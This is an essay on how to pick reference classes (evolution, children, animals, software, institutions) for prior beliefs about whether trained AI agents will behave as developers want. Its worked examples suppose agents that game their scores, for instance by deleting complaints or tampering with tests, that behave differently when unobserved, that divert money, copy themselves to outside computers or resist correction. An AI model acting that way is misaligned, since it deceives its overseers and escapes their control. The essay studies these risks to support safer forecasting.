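# Choosing reference classes for prior beliefs about how trained AI systems will behave

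## What a reference class is and why beliefs about new AI systems depend on one

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can run code, send messages and work through a long task with little supervision. After training an agent, developers have to decide how far to trust it. That decision depends largely on whether the agent will do what they want when nobody is watching.

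Nobody can settle this by observation at first, because the agent has no history and its developers are watching during any test they run. So people reason from things they take to be similar, and these comparisons suggest different answers. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who reproduced, yet it produced people who use contraception, which suggests that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Child-rearing is a more hopeful comparison, since most children go on behaving tolerably well after they leave home. A third comparison is past technology. Boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, but neither schemed against its engineers, and many technologies became safer as people gained experience with them.

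A reference class is a group of past cases that someone uses to estimate a probability for a new case. Each comparison puts the new agent in such a group and bases an expectation on how those cases turned out. The way training works helps explain why so many of these comparisons are possible for a newly trained system.

### How training produces behaviour

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The weights start out random, so at first the output is noise. The training program gives the network an input, scores the output, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the score. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. The score that training raises or lowers is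 called the training objective. Developers choose the objective and the data, and the repeated adjustments determine the weights.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next word in a large body of text, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the correct word. The resulting system can continue almost any text in the style of almost any writer, helpful or not. Post-training shapes that system into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good replies, then have it write its own replies or carry out tasks. They score the results using human raters, another model's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

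A programmer who wants a shop's software to refuse refunds above a certain sum writes a line of code to do it, and a colleague can later read that line. A developer who trains an agent for the same job penalises overpayments during training, and gets a set of weights that produced refusals in the cases that training covered. The result is a learned disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way that comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote by hand. Researchers can probe the weights for signs of this disposition, but they cannot read it as they would a line of code.

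Different dispositions can produce the same training score. Suppose developers train a coding agent on whether its programs pass a set of tests. An agent disposed to write working code will score well. So will an agent disposed to get the tests to pass by whatever means are easiest, provided that honest work was the easiest means throughout training. Passing the tests is then a proxy, something that coincided with what the developers wanted during training but may not do so later. After release, the agent may meet a job where the tests are weak and easy to tamper with. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards, and under it the two dispositions lead to different conduct. Because both dispositions fit the training scores equally well, a belief about which one training tends to produce needs other support.

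### Priors, base rates and the narrowest class

A prior is the probability someone assigns to an outcome before looking at direct evidence about a particular system. A common way to get one is to borrow a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among the members of a reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of a life insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within twelve months. The insurer takes past customers who resemble Alice as the reference class and uses the proportion who died within a year as her probability.

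Suppose that 1 in 100 women of Alice's age die within a year, and that 8 in 100 people with her heart condition do. The insurer's prior that Alice will die within a year is 1 per cent or 8 per cent depending on which group it consults, and her premium changes accordingly. The insurer should consult women of her age who have that condition if the records contain enough of them. But every added detail shrinks the class, and as Roth and Tolbert point out, a class of people identical to Alice in every way is empty.

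The reference class problem arises when an individual belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has different rates in them: Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂). John Venn, a Victorian logician, saw that the members of too wide a class have little resemblance to the case in hand, while too narrow a class has too few members to give a stable average. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which one has a reliable frequency. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates this rule with a neighbour's dachshund named Flint. Someone who knows how often dogs have fleas, and also how often dachshunds have them, should use the figure for dachshunds to judge how likely Flint is to have fleas.

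Reichenbach's rule works when one class sits inside another, as dachshunds sit inside dogs. It doesn't help with Alice, because neither of her classes is narrower than the other. In a starker example from Venn, nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit, so the two classes support opposite predictions for a consumptive Englishman. Venn thought that in practice people would go by the man's tuberculosis, since it probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. But he made clear that this judgement relies on knowledge of causes that neither statistic contains. Disputes about AI have the same structure. Hardly anyone denies that a trained agent resembles an evolved animal in some respects and a schooled child in others. People disagree about which resemblances are relevant to its behaviour.

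Reichenbach advised forming no judgement when no narrowest class exists. Thorn finds this too strict. If one class gives a rate of 0.4 and the other a rate of 0.6, and nothing else is known, it seems reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between them. This answer is sensible when the rates are close, but in the Madeira case it permits anything from 10 to 90 per cent. The range also describes only what is reasonable to believe, since consumptive Englishmen in Madeira might in fact nearly all die, or nearly all recover, without contradicting either table.

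A preference for narrow classes can also be abused. The narrowest class containing Flint is Flint alone, and its rate is either zero or one, so it can't help anyone who doesn't already know the answer. Thorn also describes a gerrymandered class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Its survival rate is close to zero by construction, so it is no guide to how long Flint will live. AI classes such as "powerful optimisers that escaped their makers' control" and "products that passed their tests and served their users well" are less crude, but they have a similar flaw because their descriptions already include the outcome.

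### Whether another meaning of probability helps

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency one. These include versions of the classical interpretation (probability as a share of equally possible cases), the logical one (the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis), the propensity one (a physical tendency in a set-up) and the subjectivist one (a person's degree of belief). On his account, then, treating a prior about a new AI system as a degree of belief is not enough to avoid the problem. Some versions of these interpretations seem to escape it, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why probability should guide reasoning or action. Someone who simply announces a 20 per cent chance that a new agent will misbehave has avoided choosing a class, but has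 given nobody else a reason to adopt the number.

A similar dispute has come up in medicine, where doctors apply results from groups of patients to individual patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read such probabilities as credences, meaning degrees of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) objects that this does not resolve the real difficulty, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations to use.

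Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what Alice's probability of dying really is when different classes give different figures. He thinks this problem goes away. In his view, a probability always relates an outcome to a condition, so Alice has no unconditional probability of dying. Her probability is 1 per cent given that she is a woman of a certain age and 8 per cent given that she has a heart condition, and these figures do not conflict. The epistemological problem is which figure should determine what the insurer believes and charges, and Hájek concedes that it remains. This is the problem that matters for AI. A high probability of misbehaviour given "product of a selection process" and a low one given "trained on human writing" may both be correct, but a developer must still decide whether to leave the agent running overnight.

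### Many predictions and a single case

Statistics can do more when there are many cases to predict. Roth and Tolbert distinguish the individual reference class problem, which is about one forecast for one individual, from the problem at scale, which is about a model that makes forecasts for a whole population. In their example, a hospital has two models that predict each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both models match the hospital's records on every group of patients anyone has checked, but they give many patients very different probabilities. It seems the hospital must pick one arbitrarily.

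Two models that disagree about individual patients need not keep disagreeing. The patients on whom they differ by more than some margin fall into two groups, those for whom the first model gives the higher figure and those for whom the second does. If there are many such patients, at least one group must be reasonably large. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than the margin, so the actual readmission rate cannot be close to both. The data therefore show that at least one model is wrong about that group, and correcting it there reduces its squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome). This process must eventually stop because squared error cannot fall below zero, and when it does, the models agree on nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two decent models to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 per cent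 of patients takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records.

They say explicitly that none of this solves the individual problem. A first-of-its-kind AI system is an individual case in their sense, because there is only one of it and no one has recorded the conduct of a population of identical systems. Since a single agent performs thousands of tasks, its developers can treat those tasks as the population and use statistics to predict how it will handle ordinary ones, which is a good argument for testing. But this method needs outcomes sampled from the same distribution as the cases to be predicted, and tests sample what the agent does under observation. Earlier models don't supply the missing data either, at least for now. There are far fewer of them than a hospital has patients, and each new model may differ from its predecessors in exactly the abilities that make its unwatched behaviour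 a concern.

### The outside view

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* contrasts two ways of making predictions. Forecasters taking the inside view predict from their understanding of the details of a problem, while those taking the outside view, also called reference class forecasting, predict from the outcomes of similar past situations. To estimate how long a house will take to build, a builder could add up the weeks each stage should need (the inside view) or look at how long comparable houses took (the outside view). The outside view is useful because people who plan from the details tend to leave out delays they have not imagined.

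The term "outside view" has since broadened. Some people use it for forecasts based on a dataset, and others for a mere feeling that strange predictions tend to be wrong. Even the strict method earned its reputation on new cases that were much like the old ones, such as one more house in a class of houses. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, which may be a good one but isn't supported by the method's record. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas. He calls such AI "in a real sense unprecedented", which is the weak point of any such exercise. He used reference classes anyway because, on some accounts, they are still the best place for a forecast to start.

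Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on what to do when it is unclear which class to use. Kahneman, who deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the real expert, recommended picking several classes and comparing their statistics. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". The classes disagree for AI agents, so most of the effort in forecasting their behavior goes into that further thinking.

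### Dangerous, safe or unknown by default

That thinking can lead to one of three verdicts about how a trained system would behave if its developers took only ordinary care. Ordinary care means the testing and correction that a competent company gives any product it intends to sell, without special measures against misbehaviour that appears only when the system is not being observed. A system is "dangerous by default" if, with only that care, it would probably have learned dispositions that lead it to act seriously against its developers' wishes. It is "safe by default" if it would probably do what they want, apart from the sort of faults that users report and engineers fix. If the past cases do not support either expectation strongly enough to rely on, the verdict is "unknown by default".

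A belief that AI agents are dangerous or safe "by default" doesn't settle how a particular agent will behave or which precautions are justified. Someone who thinks agents are dangerous by default can still expect one to behave well because its developers took far more than ordinary care. Another person may think agents are safe by default but still want burdensome precautions, since a small chance of a very large harm may justify them.

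"Unknown" is also different from a confident 50 per cent. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at one half, but ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate and might change the second's a good deal. A developer who starts from "unknown" should likewise expect to revise the prior sharply on the first good evidence about how the agent acts when it is alone.

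## Stating the question and testing whether a class is relevant

Developers choosing a reference class for a new agent first have to decide which behavior the prior is about. "Will it misbehave?" is too vague to have a base rate. Suppose a shop plans to let an agent handle refunds. One engineer worries that it will pay out wrong amounts. Another worries about reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. If the agent is scored on how few complaints remain open, for example, it might delete them. The head of security worries that it will copy itself onto another company's computers. Ordinary software has often produced wrong amounts, but programs have rarely left their makers for purposes of their own, so these three people would look up very different base rates for "misbehavior."

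The conditions and the period matter too. The agent may behave well while a clerk approves each payment but differently when it works alone. A forecast for its first night differs from one for its first five years, during which its makers may retrain it and some customers will learn how to trick it. A reference class could help with a question such as: if the developers take ordinary care and the agent handles refunds alone for a year, will it delete a complaint at least once to improve its score?

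### Choosing the unit

The unit is whatever the forecaster counts as one case, and the words "at least once" in that question determine it. A unit can be an action, such as issuing a single payment; a run, which is one task from start to finish; a system, which is one trained set of weights over its whole working life; or a lineage, which is the series of systems a developer builds.

If each run has a probability p of containing a fault, and the runs are independent, then all n runs go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one fault is therefore

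P(at least one fault in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the agent commits a fault in 1 run out of 10,000 and does 10,000 runs a night. The chance of a night without a fault is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one fault is about 63 per cent. Over a week of 70,000 runs, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent. Someone who counts runs will call this agent safe by default, while someone who counts systems may call it dangerous, even though they agree about everything it does. The better unit depends on how much harm a single fault does. The shop can correct a wrong refund in the morning, so for refunds it should care about the rate per run. If the agent copies itself to an outside computer, even one occurrence may do serious harm, so the shop should care whether the system ever does it.

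The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of one agent may not be, because they all use the same weights. If training goes wrong in 1 system out of 10,000, and each affected system misbehaves on every run, the average across all systems is still one fault per 10,000 runs. But the chance that a given system commits any fault in its 10,000 runs falls from 63 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

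Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Misbehaviour that appears only when nobody is watching is likely to be closer to the second, because the same disposition would be at work in every unwatched run. After about 30,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that independent faults are rarer than 1 in 10,000, but those runs are no evidence against a disposition that the test conditions kept from showing.

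Each reference class also has its own unit. Airlines count accidents per flight, courts count convictions per person, and a forecaster using natural selection would count species, one of which builds cities. Most people never kill anyone, but nearly every large country has murders every year, so "people" can look like a reassuring class or an alarming one depending on whether the forecaster counts by person or by country. A forecaster has to convert a rate per person before applying it to a run or a lineage, and the conversion requires an assumption about independence.

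### Separating a disposition from the harm it leads to

A learned disposition does harm only if the system has an opportunity to act on it and the safeguards fail. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that training leaves the refund agent with a disposition to divert money, that an agent with this disposition has a 50 per cent chance of finding an opportunity and taking it within a year, and that the bank's checks miss 10 per cent of such attempts. The chance that the shop loses money this way is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Two people who put the danger at 20 per cent and 1 per cent may therefore have the same view of the agent, with one estimating the chance of the disposition and the other the chance of a loss.

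Records of past cases often don't separate bad dispositions from the harm they cause. A terrier and a mastiff may be equally bad-tempered, but the mastiff's bites put more people in hospital, so hospital records make mastiffs look worse-tempered than they are. Records that show no harm can mislead in the opposite direction, because weak creatures may have bad dispositions that nobody had reason to notice. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for catastrophe, which is a harm, and catastrophes could be rare even if bad dispositions were common, as long as people contained them in time.

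The verdicts "dangerous", "safe" and "unknown" by default are about dispositions, so the natural unit for them is one system trained with ordinary care.

### What makes a class relevant

With the question fixed, the next step is to decide which past cases bear on it. The American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who had studied under Reichenbach, gave a statistical answer. He called a class A homogeneous for an outcome B if no further property C divides it into parts with different rates, so that

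P(B | A and C) = P(B | A)

for every admissible C. Properties that already include the outcome are not admissible, which disposes of gerrymandered classes like the one made up of dachshunds that died young. Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous class, where Reichenbach had recommended the narrowest with a reliable frequency. An insurer estimating Alice's chance of dying should separate smokers from non-smokers, because their death rates differ. Separating brown-eyed from blue-eyed customers would only throw away useful records.

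Salmon also recognised that a class may look homogeneous merely because nobody has yet found the property that divides it. This is a serious problem for AI, because the class "minds that came out of a selection process" is surely not homogeneous for loyalty to the process's aims, but it has too few cases for us to learn from frequencies alone which properties make the difference. An insurer with a million records can apply Salmon's definition of relevance directly, but someone with a handful of very different cases has to rely on knowledge of causes.

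*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Mary Hesse's scheme for analyzing analogies, which puts the familiar case and the new case in two columns of a table. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns, and vertical relations are the connections among properties within a column. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These horizontal relations support his conclusion only if such properties are connected to life on Earth by a vertical relation, for example if having a moon helps life to exist.

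John Stuart Mill thought that every similarity adds at least a little support to an inference, provided nobody knows the similarity to be irrelevant. An example from Peter Achinstein shows why that proviso matters. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that lines of equal length do. A single relevant similarity, however, can provide strong support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, meperidine, and their tails curved into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and later tests confirmed it. The tail reaction was good evidence because it suggested that the two drugs were acting on the body in the same way.

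Hesse set three requirements for a good argument from analogy. The cases must have observable similarities, the properties within each case must be causally related, and the new case must not be known to lack the properties that were essential to the outcome in the familiar one. The causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its smell of sulphur, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he had no causal theory to support the prediction. But he then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves unobserved cannot easily test her prediction, so a list of resemblances is much less useful to her than it was to Franklin.

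The philosopher Paul Bartha put more weight on the vertical relations. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* summarises his complaint that Hesse's theory and the common-sense rules for judging analogies depend too much on horizontal similarity and on vague ideas of what a good analogy is. In his articulation model, a person first states which factors brought about the outcome in the familiar case and which worked against it. The person then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case, and in particular whether any essential factor is known to be absent. Differences that are irrelevant to the connection do not count against the analogy.

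The argument "People evolved and they use contraception, so a trained system will pursue something other than its training objective" compares AI training to human evolution but leaves out the vertical relation, which is the reason evolution led to this outcome in humans. That reason might be that selection could act only on what our ancestors did, that contraceptives did not exist at the time, and that those ancestors had no idea of genetic success to aim at. Training also acts on what a system does, and a new system will meet options that its training did not include. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about what its developers want. If ignorance of the goal was essential to the human outcome, the analogy is weaker than it first appeared. Neural networks also differ from brains in running on silicon, but that doesn't affect the strength of this analogy.

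No general rule determines which factors are essential. The philosopher John Norton argues that every analogy depends on particular facts about the things being compared, and that more elaborate formal schemes always leave some part to judgement. A test of relevance for AI systems therefore has to be based on what people know about training and learning.

### Whether a class still counts once people understand its mechanism

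If relevance depends on causes, then understanding a past case well could be a reason to stop citing it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope drew this conclusion about human evolution, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed it.

The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead in many fields while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. Supporters point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed that growth to culture. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Human culture allowed each generation to pass on part of what it had learned. He estimated that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, so even if only one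 part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not discard billions of steps of learning after every small adjustment, so he saw no comparable untapped source of rapid progress in AI.

Pope then stated a general rule that if people understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism does not apply to AI, they have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop. He imagined a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company have been fitting landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid the explosions by not fitting landmines, and they would be foolish to worry about a general "explodeyness" that afflicts everyone who builds cars.

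In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objected that this standard would throw out most reference classes, because people usually understand some mechanism in a past case, and that mechanism rarely applies directly to the new one. He also thought EVO-Inc. would be informative, because if a company that dominated the car market had been fitting landmines to its cars, people would have reason to doubt whether companies notice obvious dangers. His main argument was that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, anyone would take that as good news about AI. The actual history must therefore be at least some bad news.

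Pope replied that most pairs of facts, such as the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, have no bearing on each other. The clowns would matter to other carmakers only if both shared a cause of bad decisions, and he denied that they did. He thought the counterfactual world was close to impossible. Discovering that he lived in it would contradict nearly all his models of how learning processes gain abilities, and he couldn't say in advance what he would then believe.

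Much of this disagreement can be put in terms of probability. Let H be what happened to humans, and let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of training processes brings about outcomes of that kind. Bayes' theorem gives

P(G | H) = P(H | G) P(G) / [P(H | G) P(G) + P(H | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose someone starts with P(G) = 0.3 and thinks that G would have made the human outcome, H, certain. If H would have had a probability of 0.1 without G, then observing H raises P(G) to 0.81. Pope thinks the peculiarities of evolution would have produced H even without G. In that case, P(H | not G) is 1, and P(G) stays at 0.3.

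Mowshowitz is right that the human case must be some evidence if the opposite case would have been, but it may be almost no evidence. Suppose P(H | not G) is 0.99. If humans had turned out otherwise, P(G) would fall from 0.3 to zero, but the actual outcome raises it only to 0.302. The strength of the evidence depends on how sure one is about the mechanism. Someone who gives Pope's explanation an 80 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the human outcome had a probability of 0.1 without G, should use 0.82 for P(H | not G), which raises P(G) to about 0.34. That person should take evolution into account but not base a forecast on it.

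Mowshowitz also observed that Pope often cites parallels between people and AI systems when they suggest a good outcome. Pope's defence was that a comparison depends on shared causes playing similar roles, not on overall similarity. He thinks that learning in a brain and training a network meet this condition, whereas the two-level structure of evolution gives any shared causes a different effect. This position is consistent, but it means that the comparison with human learning has to pass the same test. For example, an infant is born with drives that its parents did not instil, and anyone who relies on the comparison has to explain why those drives were not essential to its turning out well.

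### A checklist of causes

We can apply the same approach to all the candidate classes by asking what would make a learned disposition differ from what overseers want. Eight questions cover most of the possible causes.

Two of the differences between evolution and AI training concern how selection works. The first is that developers can change a training objective if they see it producing bad conduct, whereas nobody chose reproductive success as evolution's objective or could revise it. The second is that training acts on the mind itself, whereas evolution acts on genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning from rewards inside the body. Pope considers this second difference decisive. He argues that people in the ancestral and modern environments are separate training runs, so their different behaviour is not a case of one trained system meeting new situations. Mowshowitz does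 not find this comforting. He argues that if so much depends on the details of each training run, past good results may not carry over as developers train more capable systems on new data with new techniques.

Whether the learner can represent the goal also matters. An animal with no concept of a gene can't try to spread its genes, so selection has to work through proxies such as hunger. A system with a good concept of what its developers want doesn't need such proxies and could adopt what they want as its aim, but it could also use the concept to appear obedient. What the system learns from matters too, since a learner that takes in human language and customs may also acquire human standards and vices.

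The next two questions are how often overseers correct the learner and how much power it has relative to them. Frequent correction gives overseers more chances to remove a bad disposition before it becomes settled, provided they can see it. Relative power affects whether correction can continue. A trainer can respond to a puppy's resistance with more training, but an adult bear that resists may end the training. Power also affects the record of a class, which may show little open defiance if the learners were too weak to gain much from it.

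The seventh question is how large the distribution shift is. Two dispositions that led to the same conduct throughout training can produce conduct that differs more if the shift is large. Finally, the number of independent cases affects how much to trust the rate in a class, even if the causes match well. Ten thousand dogs from one kennel are fewer than ten thousand independent cases, and the same goes for a thousand chatbots trained from one set of pretrained weights.

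The table gives short answers for six candidate classes and for the target system, the future AI system that the prior is about.

| Question | Target system | Natural selection | Animals bred by people | People and upbringing | Software and technologies | Institutions run on metrics | Earlier machine-learning systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reward? | Developers | Nobody | Breeders and trainers | Partly parents and teachers, partly inborn drives | Usually no reward; engineers write the design | Managers or governments | Developers |
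| Mind or recipe? | Mind (the weights) | Recipe (genes) | Recipe, plus training of each animal | Mind | Neither; a design | Staff and their rules | Mind |
| Can it represent the goal? | Very probably | No, until very recently | Hardly at all | Yes, increasingly with age | No | Yes | Mostly no; recent language models, yes |
| What does it learn from? | Human text, then scored tasks | Its own life, and in humans culture | Its own life and handling by people | Other people and its own life | Usually nothing | Targets, pay and custom | Games, labelled examples or text |
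| How often can overseers correct it? | Constantly in training, less after release | There are no overseers | Daily in training, once a generation in breeding | Daily for years | After failures and with each version | At reviews and reforms | Constantly in training |
| Power relative to overseers | Uncertain, possibly greater | No overseers to compare | Usually less | Less in childhood, similar later | No aims of its own to use power for | Sometimes greater | Mostly far less |
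| Size of the shift | Uncertain, possibly very large | Very large for modern humans | Usually modest | Moderate | Usually modest | Grows as staff adapt | Usually modest, sometimes large by design |
| Independent cases | None yet | One at human level | Dozens of species | Very many people, one species | Very many | Many | Many, with shared methods |

No class matches the target system on every row. Earlier machine-learning systems come closest in how training works, but most were far weaker than the people overseeing them. Institutions understand what their overseers want and are sometimes powerful enough to resist it, but nobody makes small changes to their internal workings after every decision. Natural selection differs from AI training on most of the rows about how learning works, but human evolution is the clearest example of a very large shift.

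A row matters to the extent that the feature it describes helped cause the outcome in question, so it would be a mistake to pick the class with the most matches. If the worry is that the wrong goal will take hold during training, the important rows are those on reward, selection and learning. If the worry is that a system will later resist correction, the rows on power and oversight matter more. A class can therefore be informative about one worry and nearly useless for the other.

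Some answers may also change. Training currently adjusts a language model's weights directly. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects future systems to learn autonomously, as people do. A system that kept learning after release would have a second level of learning that its developers did not directly control. Its answer in the "mind or recipe" row would then be somewhat closer to evolution's.

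### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People can also use a checklist to settle arguments about particular comparisons. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, complained that people who worry about AI choose their analogies for the impression they create. One example was AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of developing an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young but tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered equally valid. He suspected that a retriever would not have suggested the conclusion she wanted. He made the same complaint about arguments that start from human evolution but leave out within-lifetime learning (what an individual brain learns from experience).

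Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows misbehaviour is possible, but denied that it shows misbehaviour is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between analogies that make a hypothesis worth investigating and those that are supposed to give it some degree of probability. Cotra's chimpanzee is a good analogy of the first kind, because the animal's good behaviour in youth did not guarantee good behaviour later. Barnett said that estimating a probability would require looking for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke the wrong picture. He thought people should mostly give up analogies and argue from detailed models of AI instead.

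Several of his readers thought this was asking too much. One said that Barnett's own description of the future, in which AIs are born into human society and grow up among us, brings to mind human children and their reassuring associations. Barnett answered that he had labelled it as a picture, not an argument. Another reader objected that extending current trends is also reasoning from resemblance, with the comparison hidden. Others defended the more alarming analogies. They argued that comparing AI to aliens mostly conveys how little we know, whereas comparing future systems to present ones can make people overconfident that present patterns will last. Barnett thought the word "alien" suggested something much more specific, such as a film monster bent on extermination.

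The checklist answers at least part of his question about the chimpanzee. His critics are right that nobody can forecast a new kind of system without comparing it to something, but that doesn't answer the question. Breeders selected retrievers over many generations for working with people, and nobody did that for chimpanzees. Developers also select for helpful conduct, so the retriever is the better match on who chooses the reward. The chimpanzee is the better match on power if the target system will be stronger than its overseers, because an adult chimpanzee can overpower its keeper and a retriever rarely tries to. Neither animal can understand what its owner ultimately wants from it, so both are poor guides to a system that can. Someone who prefers the chimpanzee must therefore claim that the system will be stronger than its overseers, or doubt that developers' selection resembles breeding,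 and people can investigate both claims.

It is fair to apply the same test to comparisons that suggest AI will be safe. Cotra rejected the comparison between AI and Google Maps because people decided how that program should work, and nobody designs a neural network's behaviour that way. Barnett agreed, and asked only that people examine the comparison between AI and chimpanzees just as strictly.

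### How reference class tennis arises

Forecasters use the term "reference class tennis" for an unproductive argument in which people trade competing reference classes. One person says that AI is like evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who pursue other things. The other replies that AI is like a child, and most children turn out well. The first then cites corporations that evade regulation, and the second cites aircraft, which became safer every decade. Each comparison may be accurate, but the exchange provides no way to decide which class should count for more.

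A new system belongs to many classes, and everyone roughly knows how each of them turned out, so people can choose a class for its result. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, made this charge in an exchange about predicting when AI would arrive. He argued that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that analogies, which people tend to pick after deciding what the answer ought to be, are not outside views. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He suggested looking at the class of occasions on which someone predicted an event and said it was too different from existing events for comparison, so even a forecaster who refuses to choose a class can be placed in one.

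*Outside View as Conversation-Halter* includes an exchange about aliens. If contact between societies has become more peaceful as their technology improved, then extremely advanced aliens should seemingly be extremely peaceful. Someone who extends that trend to AI systems but not to aliens needs to explain the difference. The paper's diagnosis is that people search selectively for a class that supports what they already think.

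Reference classes can still be useful. Questions in ordinary forecasting tournaments also have many possible classes, and forecasters who use reference classes still tend to do better than those who rely on the details alone. But tournament questions soon get answers, so forecasters find out when they have been choosing badly. When people argue about AI by trading reference classes, they rarely count how often anything happened, and they haven't agreed on which past cases are similar to the new one.

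People can reach part of that agreement by fixing the checklist before they look at the rates. They first write down the question, with its unit, conditions and period. They agree on which causes matter, list every class that any of them wants to include, fill in the table for every class, and judge how relevant each one is. They look up how often the outcome occurred only after they have done all this. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome before collecting the data, so that they can't later pick whichever outcome makes the drug look best. Someone who wants to include chimpanzees has to answer the same eight questions about retrievers, and can't lower the relevance of retrievers after seeing that they seldom bite.

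The protection is incomplete because people already know the outcomes when they fill in the columns. Anyone filling in the column for natural selection knows that people use contraception, and may choose causes that make the column look more or less relevant. Asking each side to fill in the columns for the classes it dislikes, and then comparing answers, would expose some of this. Removing one row at a time to see whether the judgement of relevance changes would also help. If natural selection looks relevant only when the row on power is left out, or irrelevant only because of the row on recipes, the two sides know which claim about AI systems they need to argue about.

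## Natural selection and the human case

People who expect trained systems to be dangerous by default often start from natural selection. Biologists measure its effects by inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes. A woman shares half her genes with a child and on average a quarter with a niece, so saving the lives of two nieces does about as much for her fitness as having one child. Hardly anyone thinks about nieces in this way, and that is where the argument gets its force:

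1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sweet food and sex, which went along with fitness at the time.
3. New technology, such as artificial sweeteners and contraception, lets people have these things without the benefit to fitness, and many people use it.
4. AI training resembles natural selection because it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why it scores well.
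5. So a system trained hard on a score need not want what the score measures, and it may stop producing that result once it has new options.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early version. They call something an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that rank high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, whereas the person who designed it did search. In their terms, natural selection is a "base optimiser" and the human brain is a "mesa-optimiser", an optimiser that another optimiser produced. They write the relationship as

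θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the set of weights (or, for people, whatever fixes how the brain works), π_θ is the resulting behaviour, O_base is the outer objective and O_mesa is the inner one. The outer process selects θ by scoring behaviour alone, so two inner objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score, even if they would produce very different behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution mainly to illustrate this. They said in a footnote that they did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and called it "evocative" and, to some extent, an existence proof (an example showing that something can happen).

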